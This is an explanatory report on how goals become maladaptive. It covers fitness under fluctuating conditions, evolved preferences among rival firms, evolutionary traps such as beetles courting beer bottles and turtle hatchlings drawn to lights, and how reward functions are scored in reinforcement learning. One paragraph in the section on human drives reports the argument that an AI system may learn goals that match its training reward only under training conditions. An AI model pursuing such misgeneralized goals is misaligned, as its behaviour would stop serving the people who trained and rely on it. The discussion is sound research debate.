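Biologists who care about the persistence of a lineage also have to choose how far ahead to look. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, define an organism's fitness by how fast its possible lines of descent would grow as the number of generations increases without limit, with likelier lines counting for more. If every possible line eventually dies out, the organism's fitness is zero. The Earth will not stay habitable forever, so applying this definition to the real future with no cut-off may well give the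 bee, the guppy and every other organism a fitness of zero.

### One standard in two environments

In this invented example, the environment changes but the standard stays the same. Suppose that foragers inherit one of two drives, either to eat all the sweet food they find or to eat it only up to a daily limit. The standard is the chance of surviving to adulthood, and survivors have the same number of children whichever drive they have.

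| Drive | Survival in scarcity | Survival in plenty |
|---|---|---|
| Eat all sweet food | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Stop at a daily limit | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The drive to eat everything gives a better chance of survival than the drive with a daily limit in scarcity, but a worse one in plenty. If scarcity occurs for a fraction *s* of the time, the average chance of survival is 0.7 − 0.1*s* for those who eat everything and 0.8 − 0.4*s* for those who stop at the limit. The two are equal, at about 0.67, when *s* is one third. The daily limit is maladaptive if scarcity is more common than that, and the drive to eat everything is maladaptive if scarcity is rarer.

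The reversal does not depend on any other goal the foragers have, and they need not want to survive. An aphorism from Ashby's card index, published by the Cybernetics Society, describes such reversals: "Every piece of wisdom is the worst folly in the opposite environment." That is an exaggeration here, since seven in ten of the foragers who eat everything survive even when food is plentiful.

If somebody ranked the drives by how much the foragers enjoyed their meals instead, eating everything might win in both environments.

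The break-even point of one third also depends on foragers running into scarcity separately, so that some go hungry while others have plenty. If a drought hits a whole generation at once, a simple average gives the wrong answer, because a lineage's survival rates multiply across generations. The geometric mean accounts for this, and Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, trace its use to attempts to understand selection in fluctuating environments.

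Suppose that three generations in ten face scarcity. By the simple average, the drive with a limit is slightly better, at 0.68 against 0.67. Over ten generations, however, the result for those who eat everything is 0.6³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.018, compared with about 0.013 for those with a limit. The lineage that eats everything ends up about a third larger. When scarcity strikes everyone together, the two drives break even if about one quarter of generations face scarcity, rather than one third.

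The philosopher Robert Brandon offers a simpler case, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which one organism has two offspring every year and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two offspring a year, but over two years the first lineage multiplies by four and the second by only three. Smith and colleagues describe a more extreme case, an annual plant that does best in constant conditions if all its seeds sprout at once. If sprouted seeds produce nothing during a drought, the first drought wipes out that lineage, while a lineage that leaves some seeds unsprouted in the ground survives.

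Whether a cautious drive is better than a bold one can therefore depend both on how often the environment is harsh and on whether bad years affect everyone at once.

### Rivals' goals as part of the environment

A drought comes whether or not the foragers limit their sugar. But other agents may behave differently once they know what somebody wants, so those agents' goals and knowledge are part of the environment too.

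The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition would drive out any firm that didn't behave as though it maximised profit. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows why this argument can fail when firms respond to one another.

In a hypothetical market, two firms make the same product at no cost. If they produce *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, each unit sells for 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. A firm that wants only profit does best by producing half the difference between 12 and its rival's output. When both firms want only profit, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

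Now suppose that Firm A also values sales for their own sake, and tries to maximise its profit plus 3 for every unit it sells. It now produces half the difference between 15 and Firm B's output. Firm B wants only profit, but it knows what Firm A wants. It expects Firm A to produce more, so it cuts its own output to 3. Firm A produces 6, the price drops to 3, and Firm A earns a profit of 18. Valuing sales as well as profit has therefore earned Firm A more profit than valuing profit alone.

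If Firm B can't see Firm A's goal, it keeps producing 4. Firm A then produces 5.5, the price drops to 2.5, and Firm A earns only 13.75. If both firms value sales this way and each can see the other's goal, each produces 5, the price is 2, and each earns 10.

| Visible goals | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 16 | 16 |
| A also values sales, B wants only profit | 18 | 9 |
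| Both also value sales | 10 | 10 |

Judged by profit, Firm A's desire for sales is better than pure profit-seeking when its rival can observe it and worse when its rival can't. When both firms have this desire, a firm that gave it up alone would see its profit fall from 10 to 9. Yet both would earn more if neither had it, so the goal, like the guppies' bright colours, can spread and leave everyone worse off.

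The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Heifetz and colleagues separate two effects of a goal that departs slightly from maximising the agent's own payoff. It changes what the agent does and what its rivals do. Near the best choice, a small change in the agent's own action barely lowers its payoff, but the rivals' response can raise it by much more. In the invented market, a firm that values each sale at 0.3 loses about 0.02 if its rival doesn't react, and gains about 0.38 overall if it does.

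They study games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's preferences. In almost every such game, they prove, some degree of almost any departure from payoff maximisation raises the player's own payoff. The departure could be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. But the direction matters. A little spite usually lowers a player's payoff in games where a little altruism raises it. So if more successful types become more common, the population will not settle on pure payoff maximisers.

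Selection also won't necessarily settle on the goal that does best against firms that want only profit. Valuing each sale at 3 is best against such a firm, but the best amount falls as rivals come to value sales too. In this market, 2.4 is the best amount against a rival that also values each sale at 2.4, and two such firms earn 11.52 each.

The argument depends on what rivals can see of each other's goals. Heifetz and colleagues mention work by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, among others, which shows that payoff maximisation is evolutionarily stable when players cannot observe one another's preferences. In their own example, a similar market where each player receives a noisy signal of the other's goal, selection still does not eliminate goals other than profit, which suggests that the argument may need only partial observation.

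*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* discusses a further objection, that a population whose members make each other worse off can be invaded by newcomers who imitate the existing members when they meet them and cooperate with each other. In the invented market, such newcomers would earn 10 against ordinary sales-loving firms, the same as those firms earn against each other, but two newcomers could agree to produce 3 each and earn 18. The newcomers would then spread, although the costs of learning and carrying out this two-sided strategy may prevent that.

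So far, each firm has faced whatever rival it happened to meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) studies agents who choose their partners, matched so that no two could both do better by pairing with each other instead. In this setting, neither selfish preferences nor preferences for the most efficient joint result are sure to prevail. Whether a goal is adaptive therefore depends on how agents meet, as well as on what the others want and know.

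Whether a goal helps a firm survive also depends on who else is competing. When Firm B can't see Firm A's goal, Firm A earns 13.75, which is less than the 16 it would earn by seeking only profit but more than Firm B's 10. In an economy with thousands of such pairs, firms like A would fall behind the firms that earn 16. If there were only these two firms, and the richer one eventually bought the poorer, Firm A might do well to keep its goal.

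Rivals can even be inside the agent. Ashby thought the line between an organism and its environment was partly arbitrary. A mechanic's artificial arm can count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. A child has to learn to chew without biting its tongue, so the tongue is part of what its brain has to deal with. Ashby was even willing to treat one group of nerve cells as the environment of another. In the same way, a woman's craving for sugar can count as part of the environment in which she pursues her other goals. A conflict between two of her goals is then one way for a goal to do badly in its environment, judged by whether that goal is achieved.

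### Whether fitness is a goal in disguise

People often describe fitness as if it were success at an assigned task. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls one organism fitter than another if its traits better solve the "design problems" that the environment sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this definition and objects that "design problems" is either a metaphor or a way of referring to one overall objective, which is to leave more descendants. Someone who holds that only goals can be standards might argue that if fitness is success at an objective, then calling a drive unfit still judges it by a goal.

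It is hard to find anyone who has that goal. Bees and guppies don't plan for descendants, and natural selection is not an agent. Some forms become more common because they leave more descendants than others, much as pebbles in a river get sorted by size, without any purpose, because the water carries small ones further. In another of the aphorisms that the Cybernetics Society took from his cards, Ashby calls the species "fundamentally aimless" and adds that it finds its goals as it goes along.

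Philosophers disagree about whether fitness causes anything. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew hold that fitness, in the sense biologists use to predict how common a trait will become, measures evolutionary change and does not cause it. Philosophers who think of fitness as a tendency, like fragility, usually think it helps cause organisms to leave the number of offspring they do. Selection has no aim on either view. Fragility helps explain why a glass broke, but a fragile glass that lasts for fifty years has not failed at anything.

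People's goals affect which measure of fitness they choose, but not the result they get. A conservationist who fears that a species will die out needs absolute fitness, while a geneticist who wants to know which of two variants will spread may need only relative fitness. Each result is independent of the purpose, just as a river's width is the same whether the person measuring it wants to build a bridge or swim across.

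Fitness is a standard without being a goal. If selection has no aim, calling a drive "maladaptive" amounts to predicting that its holder will tend to leave fewer descendants. Whether that gives the holder any reason to change the drive is a separate question.

Some philosophers think that living things have more at stake than how many descendants they leave. Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* starts from attempts to explain goals without mentioning value. On a common account, a system has a goal if it tends to return to a certain state after a disturbance and can get there by different routes. The body's control of water in the blood fits this account. So does a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is pushed, though hardly anybody thinks the marble has a goal.

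Defenders of that account have tried to exclude the marble by asking for more complicated causes. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, for instance, required the system to depend on variables that can change independently. Bedau answers with increasingly elaborate pendulums, none of which seems any closer to having a goal. One hangs from a rubber band that stretches as the temperature changes, so two independent variables govern it. Another has a steel weight that swings above a magnet, so two independent forces pull it back. In the last, the length of the band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

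Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its rolling has no value for anything. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as part of its organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would help the animal and would be part of a system with a goal. An animal can benefit in this way only if it has interests, or a "good of its own", that do not depend on what anybody else values. Bedau thinks a plant has such a good. Water helps the plant, though the plant has no feelings about water. The vortex in an emptying bath also needs water to keep going, but nothing is good or bad for it.

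If Bedau is right, a drought is bad for a plant even if the plant has no desires and nobody wants it. The plant's good would then be a standard that is not a goal but has more weight than a prediction about descendants. Bedau admits that we would need a theory of value to explain why plants have a good and bathtub vortices don't. He also thinks his account is compatible with the view that people project value onto the natural world, so it does not establish that the plant's good would exist without people.

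The account is awkward for maladaptive goals. If behaviour is directed at a goal only when it benefits something, an animal that pursues something that harms it and helps nobody else would seem not to have a goal. A possible answer comes from Bedau's description of the organ of balance, which he says helps the animal under normal conditions. A drive might likewise be directed at a goal because it normally helps, even if it is doing harm now. This answer would require deciding which conditions are normal, and the present ones may not be.

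A creature's good may also differ from its fitness. Bedau's examples of a plant's interests include survival and flourishing. A gardener who keeps cutting the faded flowers off an annual before they set seed can often keep it healthy and in bloom for weeks longer, but she leaves it with no descendants. She has helped the plant if its good is its health, but harmed it if its good is reproduction.

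## Goals that outlast the conditions that shaped them

A food supply can change within one lifetime, but selection usually needs many generations to change an inherited drive. Foragers whose ancestors lived with scarcity may therefore keep eating everything sweet long after food becomes plentiful.

### How a useful drive turns harmful

Selection favours a drive only through the behaviour it causes. People who ate ripe fruit because it was sweet could leave more descendants without caring about nourishment. Sweetness was a proxy for the nourishment that mattered for their fitness, and pursuing it worked because the two usually went together.

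Suppose that nine in ten sweet foods nourish a forager and raise her fitness by 2 units each, while the tenth makes her ill and lowers it by 1. A forager who eats ten sweet foods will gain 17 units on average (9 × 2 − 1). One who could tell which were nourishing, and ate only those, would gain 18. If the time or brainpower needed to tell the ten apart lowers fitness by more than 1 unit, selection will favour the forager who eats whatever tastes sweet.

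If only two in ten sweet foods now nourish the eater, each is worth an average of 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.4 units. The forager loses 4 units by eating ten, while the fussy eater still gains 4. The ability to tell the foods apart used to be worth 1 unit and is now worth 8, but the forager's descendants have inherited the liking for sweetness but not this ability. The liking harms them whenever fewer than one in three sweet foods are nourishing.

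A goal that no longer suits its conditions does more harm to someone who is better at pursuing it. A forager who finds twenty sweet foods gains 34 units in the old conditions, twice as much as one who finds ten. In the new conditions she loses 8 units, while the less skilled forager loses 4. A good memory, a car and a salary all help people get what they want, so they add to the harm when what people want is bad for them.

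In this example, only the link between sweetness and nourishment changed. *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis* points out that the things human minds evolved to respond to can also become more plentiful or more intense. Sugar has changed in all three ways. A modern shop sells more sweet food than a forager could have found, and much of it is sweeter than fruit.

The liking for sweet food will change only if people inherit different versions of it, and even then it may take a long time. Suppose one person in a hundred inherits a weaker liking, and these people leave 1% more surviving offspring than everyone else. If each child inherits the liking of one parent, the weaker version will take about 460 generations to reach half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is about 11,500 years. Even with a 10% advantage it will take about 1,200 years, far longer than the little more than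 a century that supermarkets have existed.

An animal can sometimes learn to avoid a new danger much faster than its species can evolve to avoid it. But learning takes more than one attempt, and some choices come only once in a lifetime, as *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes.

In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) tried to change spider mites' preference between two host plants through strong selection. They gave 100 females from each of twelve populations one day to choose between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf. In four populations they bred only from the mites that had chosen tomato, and in another four only from those that had chosen cucumber. In the remaining four they alternated between the two. After ten generations the preference had not shifted in any consistent direction, and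 the mites still tended to choose cucumber. The most likely reason is that the mites' inherited preferences varied too little for selection to change them.

Meanwhile, the mites' preference for cucumber had become maladaptive. At the start, they bred about equally well on cucumber and tomato, but by the end they did worse on cucumber. The plants had not changed. Mortier and Bonte suggest that chance genetic changes in the small populations made the mites worse at living on cucumber, while continuing to live on tomato kept them adapted to it. So a preference can become maladaptive because the rest of the animal changes, which fits Ashby's idea that one part of an organism can be the environment of another.

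### Evolutionary traps

An animal can't see how many descendants a choice will bring, so it responds to cues, such as a colour or a bright light, that used to lead to good outcomes. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) argue that animals make harmful choices in places people have suddenly altered because they still respond to these cues when the good outcomes no longer follow. They call this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the animal is choosing where to live. A trap can wipe out a population if its numbers fall too low before it adapts.

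According to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals in the most severe traps prefer whichever option is worst for their fitness, so they do worse than they would by choosing at random.

In the best-known example, male jewel beetles tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found them in September 1981 while looking for insects near Dongara in Western Australia. As KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts, females of the species are large, golden brown and covered in dimples, and the bottles were golden brown with small bumps near the base. The biologists placed four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles. None left until the biologists removed him, and one male held on while ants bit his genitals.

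The colour of the bottles apparently attracted the male beetles, which ignored bottles of other shades, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. The beer did not attract them, since the bottles had long been dry. The mistake could also be fatal. Rentz recalled in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that ants dragged beetles off the bottles, and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

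This is good evidence that the males mistook bottles for females, but not that the bottles reduced the number of beetles. KUNC adds that brewers removed the bumps after learning that their bottles were affecting the population, but gives no source. Scientific American's *Ignobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* notes that nobody had studied whether the bottles harmed the population. Gwynne's explanation of the mistake is another reason for caution. Sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male loses little by occasionally courting the wrong object. Where bottles are rare, an eager male may still leave more offspring than a choosy one, just as the forager who eats everything sweet does well while most sweet food is nourishing.

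There is much more data on sea turtles. Hatchlings usually leave the nest at night and crawl towards the brighter horizon, away from dark shapes such as dunes. On an undeveloped beach, this takes them to the sea. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 2018 to 2023 for a built-up stretch of the Florida coast. Surveyors examined the tracks in the sand each morning and counted a nest as disoriented if at least five hatchlings had strayed.

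Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests, and at 377 of them (36%), some hatchlings were disoriented. At those nests, an average of 54% of the hatchlings went the wrong way. Only 39% of the hatchlings that strayed reached the water, and 6% ended up on roads or in car parks. Disorientation was more common on nights with less moonlight, perhaps because artificial lights stand out more then.

McNally and colleagues did not switch any lights on or off, so their figures alone can't show how much of this the lights caused. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* reports more direct evidence from an experiment that used tiny transmitters to track 40 green turtle hatchlings as they swam away from the beach, 20 of them exposed to artificial light. With the light on, 88% of the hatchlings' tracks pointed towards it. Those hatchlings spent an average of 19.5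 minutes in the tracking area, compared with 15.8 minutes for the others, which probably gave predators more time to catch them.

The effect of artificial light on turtle populations is still hard to measure. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* explains that turtles can take decades to mature, so researchers may wait a long time to find out how many fewer adults return to breed.

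Traps can also arise without a misleading object. Lake sturgeon time their spawning by water temperature and moon phase. As the climate changes, these cues can lead them to spawn when conditions are worse for their young. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* reports experiments that exposed larvae to predators and linked the conditions that now follow spawning to lower survival.

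People can sometimes remove a trap without changing the animal. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Horváth and others on insects that breed in water and find it by the polarized light it reflects. Solar panels reflect such light even more strongly, and the insects preferred them to water and laid their eggs on them. When the researchers added white borders to the panels, the insects found them 10 to 26 times less attractive. The insects' drive had not changed, but it led fewer of them to the panels.

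A preference that evolves to suit a changed environment can be dangerous too. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, followed another population of Edith's checkerspot, the butterfly from the Californian clearings, in a Nevada meadow. Cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain, on which the caterpillars survived better than on the native *Collinsia*. In 1982, about 7% of the females tested preferred to lay their eggs on plantain, rising to about half by 1990 and all of them in 2005 and 2007.

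The meadow was sold in late 2005 and the cattle left. Grass grew up around the plantain, and the places where the butterflies laid their eggs became more than 7°C cooler. Singer and Parmesan found no butterflies there between 2008 and 2012, and they think this change killed off the population. The *Collinsia* grew mostly in drier ground, which the grass did not take over, so the butterflies would probably have survived if some had kept using the *Collinsia*.

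Yet the butterflies might have died out sooner if they had kept their old preference for *Collinsia*. After a severe frost in 1988, the survivors lived for some years in a small sheltered area where no *Collinsia* grew. Their preference for plantain may therefore have saved the population at that time, before causing its extinction twenty years later.

### Mismatch and malfunction

A sea turtle hatchling that crawls towards a street lamp is usually healthy. Its eyes and legs work as its ancestors' did, and like them, it heads for the brighter horizon. Biologists call this a mismatch between the animal's behaviour and its environment.

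The distinction relies on the idea of a selected function, the effect for which past selection kept a trait. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is its function. Karen Neander defended this account, and her fellow philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a broader version that also covers learned behaviour. On Millikan's account, a thing has a function because earlier things of its kind did something that led to more copies.

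Millikan also explained how a general function can produce a specific one. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching the animal to whatever it is sitting on, so when the chameleon sits on a brown branch, the mechanism has the function of turning it brown. Goals can work the same way. The hatchling's attraction to brightness has the function of getting it to the sea, but the specific goal it produces depends on the beach. The goal is to crawl west on a dark beach facing west, but it may be to crawl to a car park if the beach is lit.

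A drive malfunctions if it would fail to do what selection kept it for, even in the conditions in which it evolved. It is mismatched if it would succeed in those conditions but fails in the present ones. One way to tell the difference is to imagine the animal back in the earlier conditions. Most turtle hatchlings that head for a street lamp would reach the sea from a dark beach, but a blind hatchling might get lost even there. A person with Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause constant hunger, would have an abnormal appetite even among foragers, but somebody who eats too many cakes because a bakery has opened next door probably would not.

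The distinction matters in psychiatry because Jerome Wakefield uses it to define mental disorder. He says a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", which means that a mechanism in the person fails to do what natural selection preserved it to do, and that this failure harms the person by the standards of her society. An ordinary liking for sweets can cause serious illness without being a disorder, because no mechanism has failed. A man who loses all fear of heights after a brain injury may have a dysfunction but no disorder if he lives somewhere flat and the loss never harms him. Wakefield treats dysfunction as a matter of fact and harm as a matter of values.

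Mismatch and malfunction can be hard to separate when the environment affects how a goal develops. Young jackdaws learn what a mate should look like from the animals that raise them. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz found that a jackdaw raised by a person would later court people. The bird's way of learning worked as usual, but it learned from the wrong species. Putting the grown bird among other jackdaws might not help, because by then it has learned whom to court. The learned goal is therefore more like a malfunction, even though it came from a mismatch between the bird's way of learning and the environment it grew up in.

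It can also be hard to say which trait is mismatched. Lloyd and colleagues discuss atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, which may hardly have existed before farming. If so, researchers can't ask how well the disease served foragers, and would instead have to identify older traits, such as an appetite or a way of digesting food, that cause the disease when combined with a modern diet.

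### What "mismatched" assumes

*Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* defines maladaptation as "a lack of fit between a population trait and its environment". Fit also depends on a standard, although this definition seems to require only a trait and an environment. Solar panels fit an insect's attraction to polarized light extremely well, because they reflect more of it than a pond does. They are a bad fit only by another standard, such as whether the insect's eggs hatch.

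Philosophers disagree about what that standard should be. Lloyd and colleagues call a trait a mismatch if it does harm in a different environment that it did not do in the one where it evolved. They usually measure harm by fitness but also allow welfare as a measure, so they would count a disease that strikes in old age as a mismatch even if it barely affects how many children people have.

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas defines mismatch without reference to harm. On his account, a mismatch occurs when the environment changes so that a trait can no longer produce its selected effect, or produces it less well. Such a change may be good for the animal. For example, the ways mice escape from cats have no use where there are no cats, but mice are better off there.

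The two accounts also treat a trait's history differently. Birds on remote islands often have no fear of predators. Fearlessness may once have been useful because it left them free to do other things, or it may simply have done no harm. Once rats or cats reach the island, Lloyd and colleagues would call it a mismatch in either case. For Cofnas, fearlessness itself can be mismatched only if it had a selected function.

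| Case | Mismatch for Cofnas | Mismatch for Lloyd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchlings crawl towards street lamps | Yes | Yes |
| Mice flee from cats but live where there are none | Yes | Only if this now harms them |
| Rats reach birds whose fearlessness never had a function | Not of the fearlessness | Yes |

Both accounts describe facts that a biologist could discover without asking what anybody wants, at least when harm means lower fitness. But each needs a standard as well as a goal and an environment. Cofnas uses past function, and Lloyd and colleagues use present fitness or welfare. If the standard is welfare, the biologist also needs a view of what makes a life go well, which people may reasonably disagree about.

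Whether a goal still serves its past function can depend on how one describes that function. If the function of liking sweet food is to get people energy, the liking works better in a modern city than it ever did. If its function is to get them food that keeps them healthy enough to raise children, it often fails there. Both descriptions fit its history, because energy and health usually went together when food was scarce.

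### Human drives and the number of descendants

Writers on AI safety have argued about whether people's drives have failed by evolution's standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, holds that people act on the drives they evolved and do not try to maximise fitness. They like sugar and sex because those likings once led to more descendants, but they want both for their own sake. When cheap sugar and reliable contraception arrived, people kept the old likings and did not start pursuing descendants, even if they understood evolution. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that an AI system might learn goals that match what its training rewards only under training conditions. Researchers call a related problem goal misgeneralization.

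The blogger dynomight writes in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that somebody who wanted as many copies of their genes as possible would spend their time donating sperm or eggs. One Dutch man may have about 1,000 children this way, but hardly anyone wants to copy him. Judged by how many descendants a person could have, almost everybody's goals do very badly.

Jacob Cannell uses a different standard, population size, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He finds that humans are more than ten thousand times as successful by this standard as one would expect of a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproduction, there should be remains of other clever species that died out soon after they developed technology, but nobody has found any. He concludes that evolution succeeded with humans by the only measure that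 matters, even if many people don't care about having descendants.

In 2024, the United Nations projected that the world's population would reach about 8.3 billion in 2026, up from 2.5 billion in 1950. But women now have about 2.2 children on average, compared with about five in the early 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, or somewhat more where many children die young, and more than half of all countries are below that level. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

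A commenter objected to Cannell that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, even if they eventually drive the species to extinction, and does not favour large populations. Cannell replied that groups and species compete too, so selection can also act against genes that ruin the groups carrying them. The commenter answered that selection between species is much weaker than selection within them.

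The commenter is right that a large population does not show that people's genes did well against their rivals, let alone that people wanted what selection favoured. Much of the recent growth came from better food and medicine, which kept more children alive even as parents chose to have fewer. But Cannell's figure does clearly show that human drives have so far been compatible with the survival of the species.

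The answer may change over a longer period. South Korean women had about 0.75 children each in 2024. If that rate continued without migration, each generation would be a little over a third the size of the one before. After three generations, a generation would be less than a twentieth the size of the first. A drive among South Koreans to have few children would then look disastrous judged by population size, though the people who had it might have lived long and comfortable lives.

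Such a rate might not last, since people who want more children will have more descendants. If their children inherit or learn that wish, it will become more common. How fast this could happen depends partly on culture. dynomight points out that somebody who grows up where having babies is unfashionable may want fewer than somebody who grows up where children are seen as the purpose of life. When Hanson worries about cultural drift, he means changes of this kind, which can spread much faster than genes.

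The writer Kaj Sotala questions whether there was ever a single thing evolution selected people to pursue. Bacteria, for instance, may do better by producing a toxin at one time and not at another. Sotala thinks people still pursue many of the things their ancestors did, including food, friendship, status, art and children. He adds that most people still want children, and that birth rates have been falling for only a short time in evolutionary terms.

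One of Sotala's critics replied that the same drive can lead to different behaviour once people know more. Curiosity and the fear of disease are old, but for most of history nobody could wipe out smallpox. When people learned how, they set up vaccination campaigns unlike anything their ancestors had done. Sotala answered that those ancestors would still have understood the wish to get rid of a disease.

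Sotala and Yudkowsky both think that people have kept their old drives and that those drives never aimed at fitness. Sotala emphasises that people still want much the same things, while Yudkowsky emphasises that wanting them no longer has the same effect on how many descendants people leave. In the language of selected functions, some of the drives are mismatched, but none have malfunctioned.

dynomight tried to put numbers on how much has changed, using a list of seven goals that probably helped people's ancestors reproduce. Each received a score out of 10 for how strongly modern people still pursue it. Status got 10, physical needs such as food and warmth got 9.5, parenting got 7 and friendship got 6, and the average for all seven was 8.2. These scores are guesses, as the post admits, so they can't settle the dispute. They do show how someone can think that people have kept most of their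 evolved goals and still think that those goals do a poor job of maximising descendants.

Whether a goal is maladaptive here also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Someone who cares only about donating sperm would probably leave far more descendants than an ordinary man, so ordinary goals are maladaptive by Fisher's test, which allows imaginary alternatives. Singer and Parmesan's stricter test allows only alternatives that actually exist. In a country with reliable contraception, wanting four children is a real alternative to wanting one, and people who want four will usually leave more descendants. Wanting only one child is then probably maladaptive by the standard of fitness, unless having fewer siblings helps a child enough to make up the difference in later generations.

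People invented contraception to separate sex from having children, which also distinguishes it from the street lamps and the beer bottles. A couple who use it may know what the sexual drive evolved to do, and use it for that reason. By Cofnas's definition the drive is mismatched, since contraception stops it from producing one of its selected effects. By the definition that Lloyd and colleagues use, the drive is mismatched if the standard is fitness and the couple end up with fewer descendants, but not if the standard is the couple's welfare and they are happier with two children than they would have been with eight.

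## Scoring a goal by a measure of success, an environment and a learner

The couple's sexual drive fails by one standard but passes by another, even though the couple and their surroundings are the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn them reward, has a formula for scoring a goal that separates the measure of success from the environment. The formula also accounts for how well the holder of the goal can learn and plan, which this report has mostly left implicit so far.

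### The formula

A reward function is a rule that gives a learning agent a number for each situation. The agent learns to behave so that these numbers add up to as much as possible. Programmers usually write the rule themselves, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what makes one reward function better than another. Their answer borrows from evolution. The best reward function is the one that gives its holders the highest expected fitness:

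*r*∗ = the *r* in *R* that maximises 𝔼[*F*(*h*)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Part of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | a reward function | the goal |
| *R* | all the reward functions under comparison | the alternatives |
| *F* | a rule that gives each life a score | the standard |
| *E*, *P*(*E*) | a world, and how likely each world is | the environment |
| *A* | the agent, including its way of learning | the holder |
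| *h* | everything that happens to *A* as it learns from *r* in *E* | what the judge scores |

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all the worlds and all the chance events in an agent's lifetime. To estimate it, a researcher picks a reward function, draws a world at random, runs a new agent there for its whole lifetime and scores that lifetime with *F*. She repeats this many times and averages the scores, then does the same for every other reward function.

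The calculation for the foragers with two inherited drives was a simple case of this. The drives were the reward functions, survival to adulthood was *F*, and scarcity and plenty were the two worlds. But those foragers did not learn, whereas Singh and colleagues' agents have to learn how to get reward.

*Two notions of a goal*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes a goal as a target state, such as having eaten, from a goal as a measure of success. In the formula, *r* is the agent's measure of success and *F* is the judge's. The agents learn only from *r* and never receive *F*, much as people's ancestors could taste sweetness but not see how many descendants it would bring them.

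### Hungry and thirsty agents

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four connected rooms. Food stays in one corner and water in another, but the corners vary from world to world. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again, and it can't eat while thirsty. *F* is the number of steps, in a life of 75,000, that the agent spends not hungry, so drinking doesn't directly raise the score.

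They tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. These were the best numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Singh and colleagues ignored the bottom row, which seems to favour thirst, when measuring how much each reward function penalised thirst, because the agents were so rarely free of hunger. For a hungry agent, the penalty here is 0.04, the difference between −0.01 and −0.05, and fitness peaked at exactly that value. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalised thirst, but few penalties worked well. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but made this so rewarding that the agents did not eat often enough.

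A reward for eating alone did worse, even though only eating counted towards success, because of how the agents learn. An agent estimates the reward that will follow each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate a little after each step. If only eating is rewarded, drinking brings no immediate reward. The estimate for drinking rises only after the agent has crossed the grid and eaten, and the value of the meal has spread back through the estimates for all the steps in between. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

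An agent also has to try actions before it can learn from them. Its estimates of their value all start close to zero. If it gets a small penalty at every step it is hungry, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries the others too. If there is no penalty for hunger, the agent has little reason to switch. Singh and colleagues think this is why the reward functions that gave a positive reward for eating and exactly zero for everything else did very badly.

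The penalty for thirst is useful only because thirst prevents eating. If thirsty agents could eat, an agent could spend its life beside the food and would miss meals whenever it went to the water. The same penalty would then be maladaptive, judged by the same *F*.

That reward function was also the best of only 3,240 candidates. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used a program that repeatedly copied and altered the more successful reward functions. The program found one that earned more fitness in the same task, and another that did slightly better still by taking the agent's position into account. The earlier reward function was no longer the best because there were new alternatives, though the environment and the measure of success had not changed.

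### Rewards for play and novelty

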